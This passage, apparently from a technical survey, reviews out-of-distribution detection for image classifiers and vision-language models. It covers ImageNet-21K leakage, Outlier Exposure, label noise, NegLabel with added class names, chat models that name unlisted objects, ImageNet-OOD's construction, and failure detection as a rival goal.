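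In an appendix, Bitterwolf and colleagues also examined the second explanation by comparing a model with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. They wanted to see whether pretraining especially helped with NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K classes, and found no substantial difference. This is evidence against a special benefit from having learned a particular class, but the comparison does not test the effect of having seen the same photographs, as may happen with ImageNet-O.

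Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helps on other images too. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven pairs of matching classifiers on Fi-ImageNet-1k, which they built from ImageNet-1K validation images. In every pair, the version pretrained on ImageNet-21K accepted fewer unfamiliar images, by 4.7 points on average. The reduction ranged from 1.3 points for one version of DeiT3 to 10.7 points for ViT-B.

Training CLIP-pretrained classifiers on ImageNet-12K before the final fine-tuning reduced the share accepted by 3.4 points but raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. This suggests that learning from many labelled ImageNet classes improves detection more than the gain in accuracy would explain.

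Neither DINO model learned from ImageNet-21K's labels, but a comparison using them may still have a leak, because they could have seen the ImageNet-O photographs during training. Rozumnyi and colleagues identify the training collections as LVD-142M and LVD-1689M but do not list their contents, and the names alone do not show whether the photographs are included.

The DINO results are also mixed. DINOv3 was almost as good as EVA02-L on NINCO but accepted 12.6 percentage points more photographs on ImageNet-O, as expected if ImageNet-21K pretraining gave EVA02-L an advantage specific to ImageNet-O. But DINOv2 was about 12 points behind EVA02-L on both tests. Isolating the effect of having seen the ImageNet-O photographs would require two copies of the same network, one pretrained on all of ImageNet-21K and the other on ImageNet-21K without those photographs. A third copy, pretrained without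 any photographs of the ImageNet-O classes, would show how much knowledge of the classes contributes.

### Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure adds images to the training data that belong to none of the known classes. The classifier learns to label the known images as usual and to spread its probability evenly over the classes for the added images, called outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives the general form of the training loss:

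total loss = classification loss on known images + λ × loss on outliers

The constant λ sets how much the outliers count. For a classifier with K classes, the loss on an outlier x′ can be written as the cross-entropy with a uniform distribution:

L(x′) = −(1/K) [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(K)]

The teapot in the earlier example received probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% for cat, dog and horse, which gives a loss of about 1.41. Probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% would give 3.08. The loss is lowest when each class receives a third, at log 3, or about 1.10. Training on teapots would therefore push the classifier towards equal probabilities. If this carries over to other unfamiliar objects, MSP will be lower for them too.

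The outliers do not have to be the same objects the classifier will later be given, but the method works much better when they are similar. Li and colleagues found that similarity also helped with an extra "anything else" class.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not test Outlier Exposure on ImageNet-O because the method's inventors could not get it to work on ImageNet-1K with 224 by 224 pixel images, although it worked on Tiny ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel images. Hendrycks was also an author of the original paper on the method, so this is a first-hand report, but it includes no measurements or explanation. However, the survey lists large-scale image classifiers among those the method improves, so the difficulty may be specific to ImageNet rather than common to large datasets.

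Choosing suitable outliers remains difficult. In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared out-of-distribution detection with open-set recognition and concluded that Outlier Exposure was by far the most effective training method when the outliers closely matched the unfamiliar test images. Such outliers are much harder to find for large, realistic tests than for small ones. Using the rest of ImageNet-21K, an obvious source for an ImageNet-1K classifier, would recreate the leak because ImageNet-O and SSB-hard come from the same collection.

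### Wrong labels in the training data

The labels on the ordinary training images also affect detection. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with both its 100 detailed classes and its 20 broad ones, and a set of clothing photographs from shopping websites. For each dataset, they had correct labels and at least one set of labels with real errors, and they created artificial errors at the same rates.

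The researchers used 22 sets of training labels, of which 4 were correct, 6 had real errors and 12 had artificial errors. They trained three types of network on each set, with three random starting points, and saved two versions from each training run, giving 22 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 396 classifiers. They tested these classifiers with 20 post-hoc scores on seven unfamiliar datasets, including digits, textures, satellite images and food. They always used correct labels for testing.

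With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC across all classifiers and scores fell by more than five points. The table gives results for real label errors. Each value is the median over the seven unfamiliar datasets for whichever classifier worked best with that score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, correct labels | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing, correct labels | Clothing, 38% wrong |
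|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3% | 85.2% | 82.5% | 77.6% | 66.0% |
| Energy | 91.3% | 84.9% | 83.0% | 85.2% | 76.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| ViM | 95.7% | 89.9% | 86.3% | 89.0% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 91.0% |
| GRAM | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 89.1% |

GRAM compares the correlations between an image's features at several layers with those of the training images. It had the best overall results with ResNet-18, but was often worse than chance with the other two types of network.

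Scores based on distances between features generally worked best with wrong labels, probably because they depend less on the classifier's prediction. Only four of the 20 scores had a median AUROC of at least 60% for separating wrongly labelled known images from unfamiliar ones: Mahalanobis, a version of Mahalanobis that uses several layers, ViM and GRAM. None of the other 16 exceeded 55%.

Wrong labels spread evenly over all images harmed detection more than the same number of people's real labelling mistakes. People tend to mislabel particular classes and ambiguous pictures, so a network can learn to be less confident about those and remain confident about the rest. Random errors have no such pattern, so they lower its confidence on all known images. Stopping training early, when accuracy on correctly labelled validation images was highest, improved detection for almost all the scores.

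None of these classifiers learned to recognise the ImageNet-1K classes, and most of the unfamiliar images were very different from the known ones. In a harder test, the researchers trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on half the classes in a set of bird species or aircraft models and tested them on the other half. Adding random label errors again pushed the AUROC towards 50%. Vaze and colleagues had avoided ImageNet pretraining for the same datasets because ImageNet contains some of the held-out classes. The networks did poorly here even though they may have benefited from exposure to some of those classes in pretraining.

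## Vision-language models given the names of known and unknown classes

The pretraining data for the bird and aircraft classifiers may have included some of their "unknown" classes. This is probably usual for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The best known, CLIP, learned from 400 million pairs collected from the web, which very likely included pictures of a T. rex labeled with its name. If a developer gives CLIP the 1,000 ImageNet-1K class names to choose from, it still cannot choose "T. rex", because that name is not on the list.

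*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines an image as unfamiliar if it belongs to none of the classes in use, even if similar images were in the model's pretraining data. A good result therefore shows that the model can detect when a photograph fits none of the listed names, but it isn't evidence about objects absent from the pretraining data.

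### Matching photographs to names

CLIP has two networks, one that turns a photograph into a vector and one that turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training brings each photograph's vector close to the vector of its text, as measured by cosine similarity. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify a photograph, a researcher writes a phrase such as "this is a photo of a triceratops" for each class and picks the class whose phrase vector is most similar to the photograph's vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on labelled images of the listed classes.

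Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM) to flag photographs that fit none of the listed names. If s₁ to s_K are a photograph's cosine similarities with the K class names, then

MCM(x) = max exp(sₖ/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

MCM is the maximum softmax probability with cosine similarities in place of logits. The temperature τ matters a great deal because the similarities are close together, typically around 0.3 for a matching name and 0.1 for a non-matching one. Ming and colleagues set τ to 1, which makes MCM rank photographs almost exactly by the gap between the highest similarity and the average. Rozumnyi and colleagues set it to 0.01, so if the best name's similarity is 0.05 higher than the second best's, its probability is about 148 times as high.

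Ming and colleagues argue that softmax helps with CLIP, although it can discard useful information about the level of the logits in an ordinary classifier. An unfamiliar photograph tends to be about equally similar to all the class names, while a familiar one has a best match further above the average. The highest similarity alone overlaps heavily between the two groups, but softmax separates them better because it reflects the gap between the best match and the rest. Ming and colleagues prove that softmax accepts no more unfamiliar images than the highest similarity does if the temperature is high enough and the similarities of unfamiliar images are even enough. The earlier LogitGap tests of CLIP on ImageNet-O fit this argument, since the top softmax probability did slightly better than MaxLogit and clearly better than energy.

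MCM works best with short lists of classes. When the list had ten ImageNet classes, it accepted 0.3% of unfamiliar photographs as familiar, averaged over sets of plants, scenes and textures, compared with 32.6% when the list had 100. One likely reason is that a longer list gives an unfamiliar photograph more chances to resemble one of its classes.

### Adding the names of other things

A developer can also give the model names of things outside the known classes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, call these negative labels, and their score, NegLabel, adds them to the denominator. With M added names whose similarities to the photograph are n₁ to n_M,

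NegLabel(x) = A / (A + B)

A = exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)

B = exp(n₁/τ) + … + exp(n_M/τ)

The score is the share of the total that falls on the known names. Suppose a model knows the names triceratops, armadillo and bagel, and a developer adds T. rex and verdigris. Two photographs have these invented similarities:

| Name | Photograph of a T. rex | Photograph of a triceratops |
|---|---|---|
| triceratops (known) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
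| armadillo (known) | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| bagel (known) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| T. rex (added) | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| verdigris (added) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With τ at 0.01, MCM gives the T. rex photograph 99.3% and the triceratops photograph more than 99.9%, so both look familiar. In the NegLabel score for the T. rex photograph, dividing every term by exp(27) leaves about 1.007 for the known names and 20.09 for the added ones, so the score is 1.007 / 21.09, or 4.8%. The triceratops photograph scores 98.2%.

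The result in this example depends entirely on adding the name "T. rex". If "verdigris" were the only added name, the T. rex photograph would still score almost 100%. An added name also lets the model use features that an ImageNet-1K classifier does not need to learn. Features that distinguish a T. rex from a triceratops now count as evidence against the known classes.

MCM's numerator is the largest term for any known name, while NegLabel's is the sum of the terms for all the known names. If a photograph of a dog is equally similar to "husky" and "Alaskan malamute", and both are on the list, MCM's score is at most 50%. NegLabel's score can still be close to 100%, which is appropriate because confusion between two known classes doesn't make a photograph unfamiliar.

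Jiang and colleagues take their negative names from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet. They measure how far each word's vector is from those of the known class names and keep the 10,000 most distant words, because a photograph of a known class should match none of the negative names. They also divide the negative names into groups, compute a score for each group and average the scores, which reduces the effect of a few accidental matches.

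In their theoretical argument for using so many names, each name is a separate test. Suppose an added name has a 1% chance of matching a familiar photograph and a 2% chance of matching an unfamiliar one. With 100 names, the familiar photograph is expected to match 1 and the unfamiliar one 2, with standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.4, so the counts overlap heavily. With 10,000 names, the expected counts are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so they hardly overlap.

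This works only if photographs of unknown classes match distant words more often than photographs of known classes do. That is plausible for a photograph of a cracked wall, but much less so for a T. rex, which is no more likely than a known class such as triceratops to match the name of an unrelated thing. Choosing names by their distance from the known classes has nevertheless remained common. *NegAS* (2026), for example, has a language model write candidate names for an object detector and keeps those least similar to the known classes.

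### Results on ImageNet-O and Fi-ImageNet-1k

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues compared lists of added names on eight vision-language models, including two versions of CLIP and two of SigLIP, a similar model. None had been trained specifically for ImageNet. One list contained 5,000 distant words from WordNet. For another, the researchers asked the language model GPT-5.4 for 20 things easily confused with each ImageNet-1K class but not belonging to it. The prompt gave examples, such as the Dutch shepherd for the German shepherd and a ticket kiosk for a cash machine. After removing names and synonyms of ImageNet-1K classes, the researchers had about 19,600 of these "siblings".

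The table shows the share of unfamiliar photographs accepted (FPR95), averaged over the eight models. Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of images from ImageNet-1K's validation set that turned out to show none of the listed classes.

| Added names | ImageNet-O | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | iNaturalist plants | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 60.8% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 41.8% | 55.3% |
| WordNet | 57.6% | 74.6% | 44.9% | 1.2% | 66.4% |
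| GPT-5.4 siblings | 53.4% | 58.6% | 50.4% | 40.4% | 72.4% |
| WordNet and siblings | 47.6% | 58.8% | 40.7% | 5.2% | 67.9% |
| True labels | 19.0% | 13.8% | 5.3% | – | 7.5% |

For Fi-ImageNet-1k, the researchers also took each model's best result from seven scores that use no added names. This lowered the average only to 77.8%. Four of the eight models did best with GL-MCM (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which also matches small regions of the photograph to the class names.

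WordNet names helped surprisingly little on ImageNet-O. The candidates included names for the ImageNet-O classes, which also come from WordNet, but the selection keeps only words far from every known class and probably discarded many of the most helpful names. Adding siblings to the WordNet list lowered the share of images accepted by another 10 points. On the plant photographs, WordNet names alone were almost perfect and the siblings were nearly useless, perhaps because ImageNet-1K has few plant classes and therefore few plant siblings.

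Adding names can make detection worse. An additional name can only lower a photograph's NegLabel score, whether the photograph is familiar or not. The sibling names raised the share of plant photographs accepted from 1.2% to 5.2%, so they must also have lowered the scores of familiar photographs, and with them the threshold that accepts 95% of those photographs. A photograph of a German shepherd, for example, is quite similar to the name "Dutch shepherd", which lowers its score. On textures, all three lists did worse than MCM with no added names.

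The siblings suit Fi-ImageNet-1k especially well, since more than half of its images show a close relative of the class they were originally labelled with. The researchers also used this test to choose the number of siblings per class and the number of WordNet words, so the 58.6% is somewhat favourable. They did not tune the lists on ImageNet-O in this way.

The wording of the request to the language model also matters. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EOE, an earlier method that asks for 500 unfamiliar categories for the whole list of classes at once. It accepted between 70.2% and 83.4% of Fi-ImageNet-1k, depending on which of three published prompts they used. The prompt that accepted the fewest of those images accepted the highest share of photographs of places, 66.9% compared with 54.4% for the best prompt. The results on Fi-ImageNet-1k also varied when they repeated the same request, with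 a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 points for the siblings.

Ordinary classifiers still did better on ImageNet-O. With the best of 21 scores for each, the eight classifiers in the same study accepted 34.2% of its photographs on average, while the vision-language models with both lists of names accepted 47.6%. But five of those classifiers had been trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-O's photographs. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the vision-language models with siblings did better, accepting 58.6% compared with 69.7% for the classifiers. Even the best combination there, SigLIP 2 with both lists, accepted 51.2%.

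### Supplying the true labels

The last row of the table shows the results when the added names were the correct labels of the test photographs. For Fi-ImageNet-1k, these were the names of the 522 different things in its images. Nobody could use this as a detector, because a developer would need to know in advance every unlisted thing that users will photograph. The result is a bound on how well NegLabel might do with an ideal list of names.

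It is an empirical bound rather than a mathematical limit, and a different score or better phrasing might lower it further. A practical list probably cannot reach this bound, even if it includes every correct name. The list of true labels contains almost no other names, while a practical list needs thousands of them, some of which will match familiar photographs by accident and lower the threshold.

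On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the gap between the siblings and the true labels is 45 points. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that current models already represent the images well enough, and that the difficulty is finding the right names. This is persuasive for stronger models such as SigLIP 2, which accepted only 6.0% of the images when given the true labels. The smaller CLIP accepted 33.6%, so the right names would not be enough for that model.

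The gap between the two combined lists and the true labels is smaller on ImageNet-O, at 29 points. Part of the remaining 19.0% isn't an error, because the researchers used all 2,000 photographs, including those that contain a known object.

As in the theory of learnability, the developer does not know which unfamiliar images will arrive. Vision-language models make it easier to specify unfamiliar classes, because the developer can name them without collecting photographs, but someone still has to think of the names.

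### Chat models that can name anything

A multimodal chat model, such as GPT-4o, accepts images and writes text, so it doesn't need a list of added names. It can answer "seagull" to a photograph of a seagull even when no listed class fits, though whether it does depends on the model and the instructions.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave four chat models all 1,000 ImageNet-1K class names and told them to choose exactly one. The researchers had relabelled 31,250 validation images and found no object from any listed class in 1,345 of them. The models sometimes ignored the instruction and named something else:

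| Model | Answers outside the list, all images | Images with no listed class |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 5.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 26.8% | 42.5% |

All four models answered outside the list more often when nothing on it was correct, so their answers give some information about whether an object is unfamiliar, but not much. If a developer treated every answer outside the list as a sign of an unfamiliar object, GPT-4o would accept 95.2% of the images with a listed object and 83.6% of those without one. That is roughly an FPR95 of 84%, about what the larger CLIP achieved on Fi-ImageNet-1k without added names, though the two sets of images differ.

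The comparison also puts the chat models at a disadvantage because they were not given the option to decline. A model that chose a listed name for an unlisted object was following its instructions. An answer outside the list does not always mean that the model detected something unfamiliar, since some of these answers were other names for a listed class. GPT-4o gave 1,427 answers outside the list for images that did contain a listed object, and matching each one to the most similar class name recovered a correct label in 334 cases.

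Kisel and colleagues used this matching to measure accuracy. They also let the models name each image freely and converted the answers in the same way. On the corrected labels, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 71.4% with strict choice from the list to 76.7% with free naming, while GPT-4o's fell from 81.3% to 77.6%. Converting every answer to a listed name is useful for comparing accuracy, but it removes the evidence that a detector would need, because an unlisted name may be a sign of an unlisted object. For one photograph, GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet-1K class, while the annotators had chosen "albatross" and "mountain" from the list.

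In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether chat models decline to answer multiple-choice questions about images when the correct option has been removed. A model passed a pair of questions only if it answered the original correctly and, with the correct option gone, either declined to choose or gave the missing answer itself. GPT-4V passed on 49.0% of the pairs without any hint, 50.5% when the options included "None of the above", and 56.1% when the prompt told it to give that answer if every option was wrong. Its accuracy on the original questions was 80.0%, which sets an approximate ceiling on its pass rate.

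With the extra option, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 0.6% to 38.8%, but the larger LLaVA-NeXT's fell from 53.2% to 29.9%. The prompt with the extra option also told the models to answer with a letter directly, which may have made some of them less likely to decline in their own words. GPT-4V was better at declining when all the options were irrelevant to the question. It passed 61.2% of those pairs without a hint, even though its accuracy on the original questions in that test was lower, at 75.8%. When only the correct answer is missing, the plausible wrong answers that remain act much like the similar known classes in a near-OOD test.

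These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest current models perform. But in later work on a small model, questions were still difficult when the correct answer was missing from the options. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, looked for internal features of LLaVA-1.6 that are active when it correctly declines and others that are active when it correctly answers. They then strengthened the first group and weakened the second while the model processed the image and question. This improved the balance between answering and declining most clearly when the question did not fit the image or the options did not fit the question. When only the correct option was missing, rejecting low-confidence answers remained competitive with this method.

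How reliably models decline to answer also depends on what makes a question unanswerable. *MMOOC* (2026), a test of refusal in multimodal models, reports large differences between models and between kinds of question. *TRAPSBench* (2026) compares nonsensical questions, such as one about the weight of a colour, with questions that can't be answered from the information in the picture. All sixteen models tested were better on average at noticing the nonsensical questions, typically by a factor of about four. A model can detect nonsense from the text alone, so a high refusal rate on such questions is weak evidence that it would notice an unlisted object in a photograph.

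## Controlled comparison: new classes against new image styles

A test set that contains only unfamiliar classes can still give a misleading result. If its photographs come from a different source than those of the familiar classes, a detector can separate the two groups by colour, sharpness or compression alone.

Ahmed and Courville (2019) demonstrated this in *Detecting semantic anomalies* with a model that uses no information about objects. They fitted a simple distribution to the pixel colours of CIFAR-10 photographs and flagged images whose colours were improbable under it. Average precision, an estimate of AUPR, was between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of five standard tests. On the fifth, a set of cropped scenes, it was 58.1%, but measuring how many edges an image contained gave about 87.5%.

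They then treated nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and the tenth as unknown, and repeated this for each class. All the images now came from one collection, and the colour model's average precision was 11.2%, compared with about 10% for chance. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a trained classifier reached 34.9%, so the classifier's confidence carried some information about new classes that pixel colours did not. With closely related ImageNet classes, the advantage over chance could be small. For six kinds of spider, MSP scored 21.2%, compared with 16.7% for chance.

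### The construction of ImageNet-OOD

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a controlled test for ImageNet-1K classifiers. The photographs of unfamiliar classes come from ImageNet-21K, as in ImageNet-O, but the researchers did not favour photographs that a particular classifier gets wrong.

Much of the work was removing classes that might include known objects. The researchers first removed the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes and every class above or below them in WordNet's hierarchy. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream, an ImageNet-1K class. ImageNet-O, by contrast, contains "pastry dough", although "dough" is an ImageNet-1K class.

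WordNet is less reliable for living things. It does not place "cattle" under "herbivore", so the rule above would have missed that overlap. The researchers therefore removed the classes listed under "organism", which left the set without animals.

This still left 5,074 classes, and comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have taken more than five million comparisons. The researchers compared each new class only with known classes that had the same direct parent, which left 13,831 pairs. For example, they compared the coffee maker and the oven with the microwave, a known class. They looked at example photographs and rejected classes that people cannot reliably tell apart from known ones, such as the viola, which is hard to distinguish from the violin.

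They also removed classes that a network could reasonably treat as part of a known class. For example, a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could count as an unusual example of a known class. To avoid such cases, they broadened each ImageNet-1K class as far up the hierarchy as they could without merging it with another, and excluded candidate classes that fell inside the broader class.

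Finally, they inspected the 1,000 photographs whose ResNet-50 features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K validation images. At this stage they dropped "aqualung", among other classes, because nearly all its photographs show a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet-1K class. The finished set has 31,807 photographs in 637 classes, mostly manufactured objects and foods, such as sitars, carburettors and fried eggs.

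### Results on new classes

Yang and colleagues tested nine detection scores on 13 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K. Two of the scores are new to this report. Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, and ASH-B removes many of the feature values before computing an energy score. The table shows AUROC averaged over the networks. The familiar images are ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs in the first two columns and sketches of ImageNet-1K classes in the last.

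| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, with sketches as the familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

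On OpenImage-O, ASH-B was 5.5 points better than MSP and ViM was 4.3 points better. On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Cosine had the largest gain over MSP, at 0.9 points. MaxLogit gained 0.7 points, ViM did no better than MSP, and ASH-B was slightly worse.

The researchers looked at the photographs on which the newer scores differed most from MSP. ViM tended to flag images that look like textures, and ASH-B tended to flag images that look like text. Such images seem to be more common in OpenImage-O, which would favour both scores there. But the two test sets also contain different classes, so style may not explain the whole difference.

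Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared OOD detection with open-set recognition, using a ResNet-50 and a different selection of ImageNet-21K classes. On the harder new classes, MSP, MaxLogit and energy all had an AUROC of about 75%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of known classes, MSP had an AUROC of 80.5%, MaxLogit 86.7% and energy 87.0%. MaxLogit and energy were better than MSP at detecting a change of style but no better at detecting a new class. Wang and colleagues still recommend MaxLogit, partly because they count detecting a change of style as a success.

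These results may not apply to newer networks and scores. In Müller and Hein's tests of ConvNeXtV2-B, Mahalanobis++ detected near-OOD images much better than MSP did, though that network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, unlike the 13 networks in the table.

### Sensitivity to style

Every AUROC in the table's last column is below 50%, and all the newer scores did worse than MSP. A sketch of a known object usually received a lower score than a photograph of an unknown one. For example, a pencil drawing of an accordion would tend to be scored as less familiar than a photograph of a sitar.

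Yang and colleagues tested whether ImageNet-R images, such as sketches, are easier to detect than ImageNet-OOD photographs only because they are further from the training images. They measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained without labels on a separate image collection, and divided each dataset into 100 groups by this distance. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the ImageNet-R images more easily than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant. These results make distance alone a less likely explanation, though they depend on one network's measure of distance.

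A small change to one photograph had a similar effect. The researchers zoomed in on an ostrich that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with nearly 100% confidence. The label stayed correct and the confidence fell only to 98%, still higher than for 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD photographs. Before the zoom, the ostrich's energy, ViM and ReAct scores were also higher than those of 99% of the ImageNet-OOD photographs. Afterwards, its energy score was higher than those of 83.7% of them, and its ViM and ReAct scores were higher than those of only about 61%.

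Image style can affect the scores even without training. With untrained ResNet-50 networks, detectors tended to flag strongly blurred images as unfamiliar and accept noisy ones as familiar. Their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was about 50%, as expected for networks with no known classes. But they rated ImageNet-R images as familiar, whereas with trained networks they rated them as unfamiliar, so the experiment does not explain the trained networks' results.

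### Failure detection as a rival goal

So far, a good detector has been one that accepts known classes and rejects unknown ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that this is often the wrong goal. Most researchers say they want to prevent a classifier's mistakes, and it also makes mistakes on known classes. In failure detection, the system should accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. An image of an unknown class always counts as a failure, because every available label is wrong.

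An invented example shows how the same detectors can rank differently under the two goals. A classifier has a class for accordions but not for sitars, and it receives four kinds of images, 100 of each. Detectors A and B each accept or reject every image.

| Images | Classifier's label | Number | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of accordions (known class, usual style) | right | 80 | 76 | 78 |
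| | wrong | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Drawings of accordions (known class, unusual style) | right | 40 | 34 | 37 |
| | wrong | 60 | 16 | 54 |
| Photographs of sitars (unknown class, usual style) | wrong | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Drawings of sitars (unknown class, unusual style) | wrong | 100 | 15 | 15 |

B is better at detecting new classes. It accepts 185 of the 200 accordions and rejects 160 of the 200 sitars, so 86% of its decisions are correct, compared with 72.5% for A. A is better at detecting failures, with 82.5% of its decisions correct, compared with 71% for B. Both detectors reject the same number of sitars, so B scores higher on new classes only because it accepts more of the accordions that the classifier labels wrongly.

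Jaeger and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate among accepted images and averaging it over all thresholds. At the thresholds in the example, the error rate is 35% for A (60 of 170 accepted images) and 49% for B (110 of 225). In tests on new classes, they leave out images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong, so that a detector gains nothing by accepting them. A simple softmax score was the best method overall in their comparison, which covered corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes.

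MaxLogit's small gain on ImageNet-OOD arose in much the same way as B's advantage. Yang and colleagues separated the known images by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly:

| AUROC for separating | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctly labelled known images from new classes | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| wrongly labelled known images from new classes | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
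| correctly labelled known images from wrongly labelled ones | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

For a classifier with 76% accuracy, the first two rows give an overall AUROC of 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for MaxLogit. MaxLogit scores about half a point lower than MSP on correctly labelled images and 1.7 points higher on wrongly labelled ones. This may help someone looking for new classes, but more of the classifier's mistakes are then treated as familiar.

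When the researchers measured failure detection instead, MSP was the best of the nine scores in all five tests. With ordinary ImageNet-1K images and ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 86.9%, compared with 84.8% for Max-Cosine and 84.1% for MaxLogit. With sketches in place of the ordinary images, its AUROC was 76.8%, compared with 72.6% for the next best scores.

MSP still rejects many correct answers when the style changes. At a threshold that rejected 75% of ImageNet-OOD, it also rejected 18% of correctly classified photographs from ImageNet-1K, 41.9% of correctly classified images from ImageNet-R and 53.6% of those with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. For ViM, the figures were 22.2%, 68.8% and 85.3%. *TrustLoRA* (2025) likewise reports that changes of style on CIFAR-10 make a classifier's mistakes much harder to separate from its correct answers.

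### Disagreement about unusual images of known classes

Researchers still disagree about whether a detector should flag a known class in a new style, such as a drawing of an accordion. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count such images as in-distribution. *COOkeD* (2025) adopts the same definition, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes tests based on it. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats corrupted and artistic versions of ImageNet classes as images the detector should flag.

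*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a system should sometimes reject such images even when the classifier labels them correctly. A classifier may be right by coincidence on an image too degraded for its answer to be trusted. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreed boundary between harmless changes and ones that make a prediction untrustworthy. Failure detection does not need this boundary, but it counts a lucky guess as a success.

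The better goal depends on what happens to rejected images. Ahmed and Courville describe a wildlife identification tool that should ask an expert about a possible new species. If the tool rejected every image it was likely to mislabel, the expert would also receive many poor photographs of common species. If a system acts on its labels without review, a wrong label does similar harm whether the object is known or unknown.

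### The limits of controlling for style

Drawing all the images from one collection makes it easier to attribute a detector's success to the new classes, but it does not remove every difference in style. Ahmed and Courville note that photographs of ringneck snakes often show the snake in a person's hand and race cars usually appear on race tracks. A detector could respond to the hand or the track. They recommend holding out each class in turn, so that the result depends less on any one of these associations.

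Rozumnyi and colleagues object that the ImageNet-OOD photographs come from outside ImageNet-1K and may still differ from it in style. Untrained networks could not separate the two sets, which suggests that any simple visual difference is small, but a trained network might respond to subtler differences.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by dividing ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown, with closely related classes on opposite sides of the split. This suits vision-language models because a developer can give them a shorter list of class names. A standard ImageNet-1K classifier would need retraining because it has already learned the classes that the test treats as unknown.

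Controlled tests are also less realistic. When a wildlife camera moves to another forest, new species appear along with new backgrounds and lighting. A detector that responds to style may then flag some new species that a controlled test suggests it would miss, but it would also flag familiar animals in the new surroundings. ImageNet-OOD contains no animals, and it excludes pairs such as the viola and the violin because people confuse them. These exclusions make the labels more trustworthy, but they also leave out some of the confusions that a classifier is most likely to face in use.

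## Test sets checked image by image

Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in about a fifth of the ImageNet-O photographs they sampled. They concluded that a difficult test set can be free of such objects only if people check every image. Software that could filter them out would already solve the detection problem.

### The construction of NINCO

The test set NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. More than half of the classes are species from iNaturalist, a website where people record and identify living things. The others include foods, household objects, musical instruments and a few scenes.

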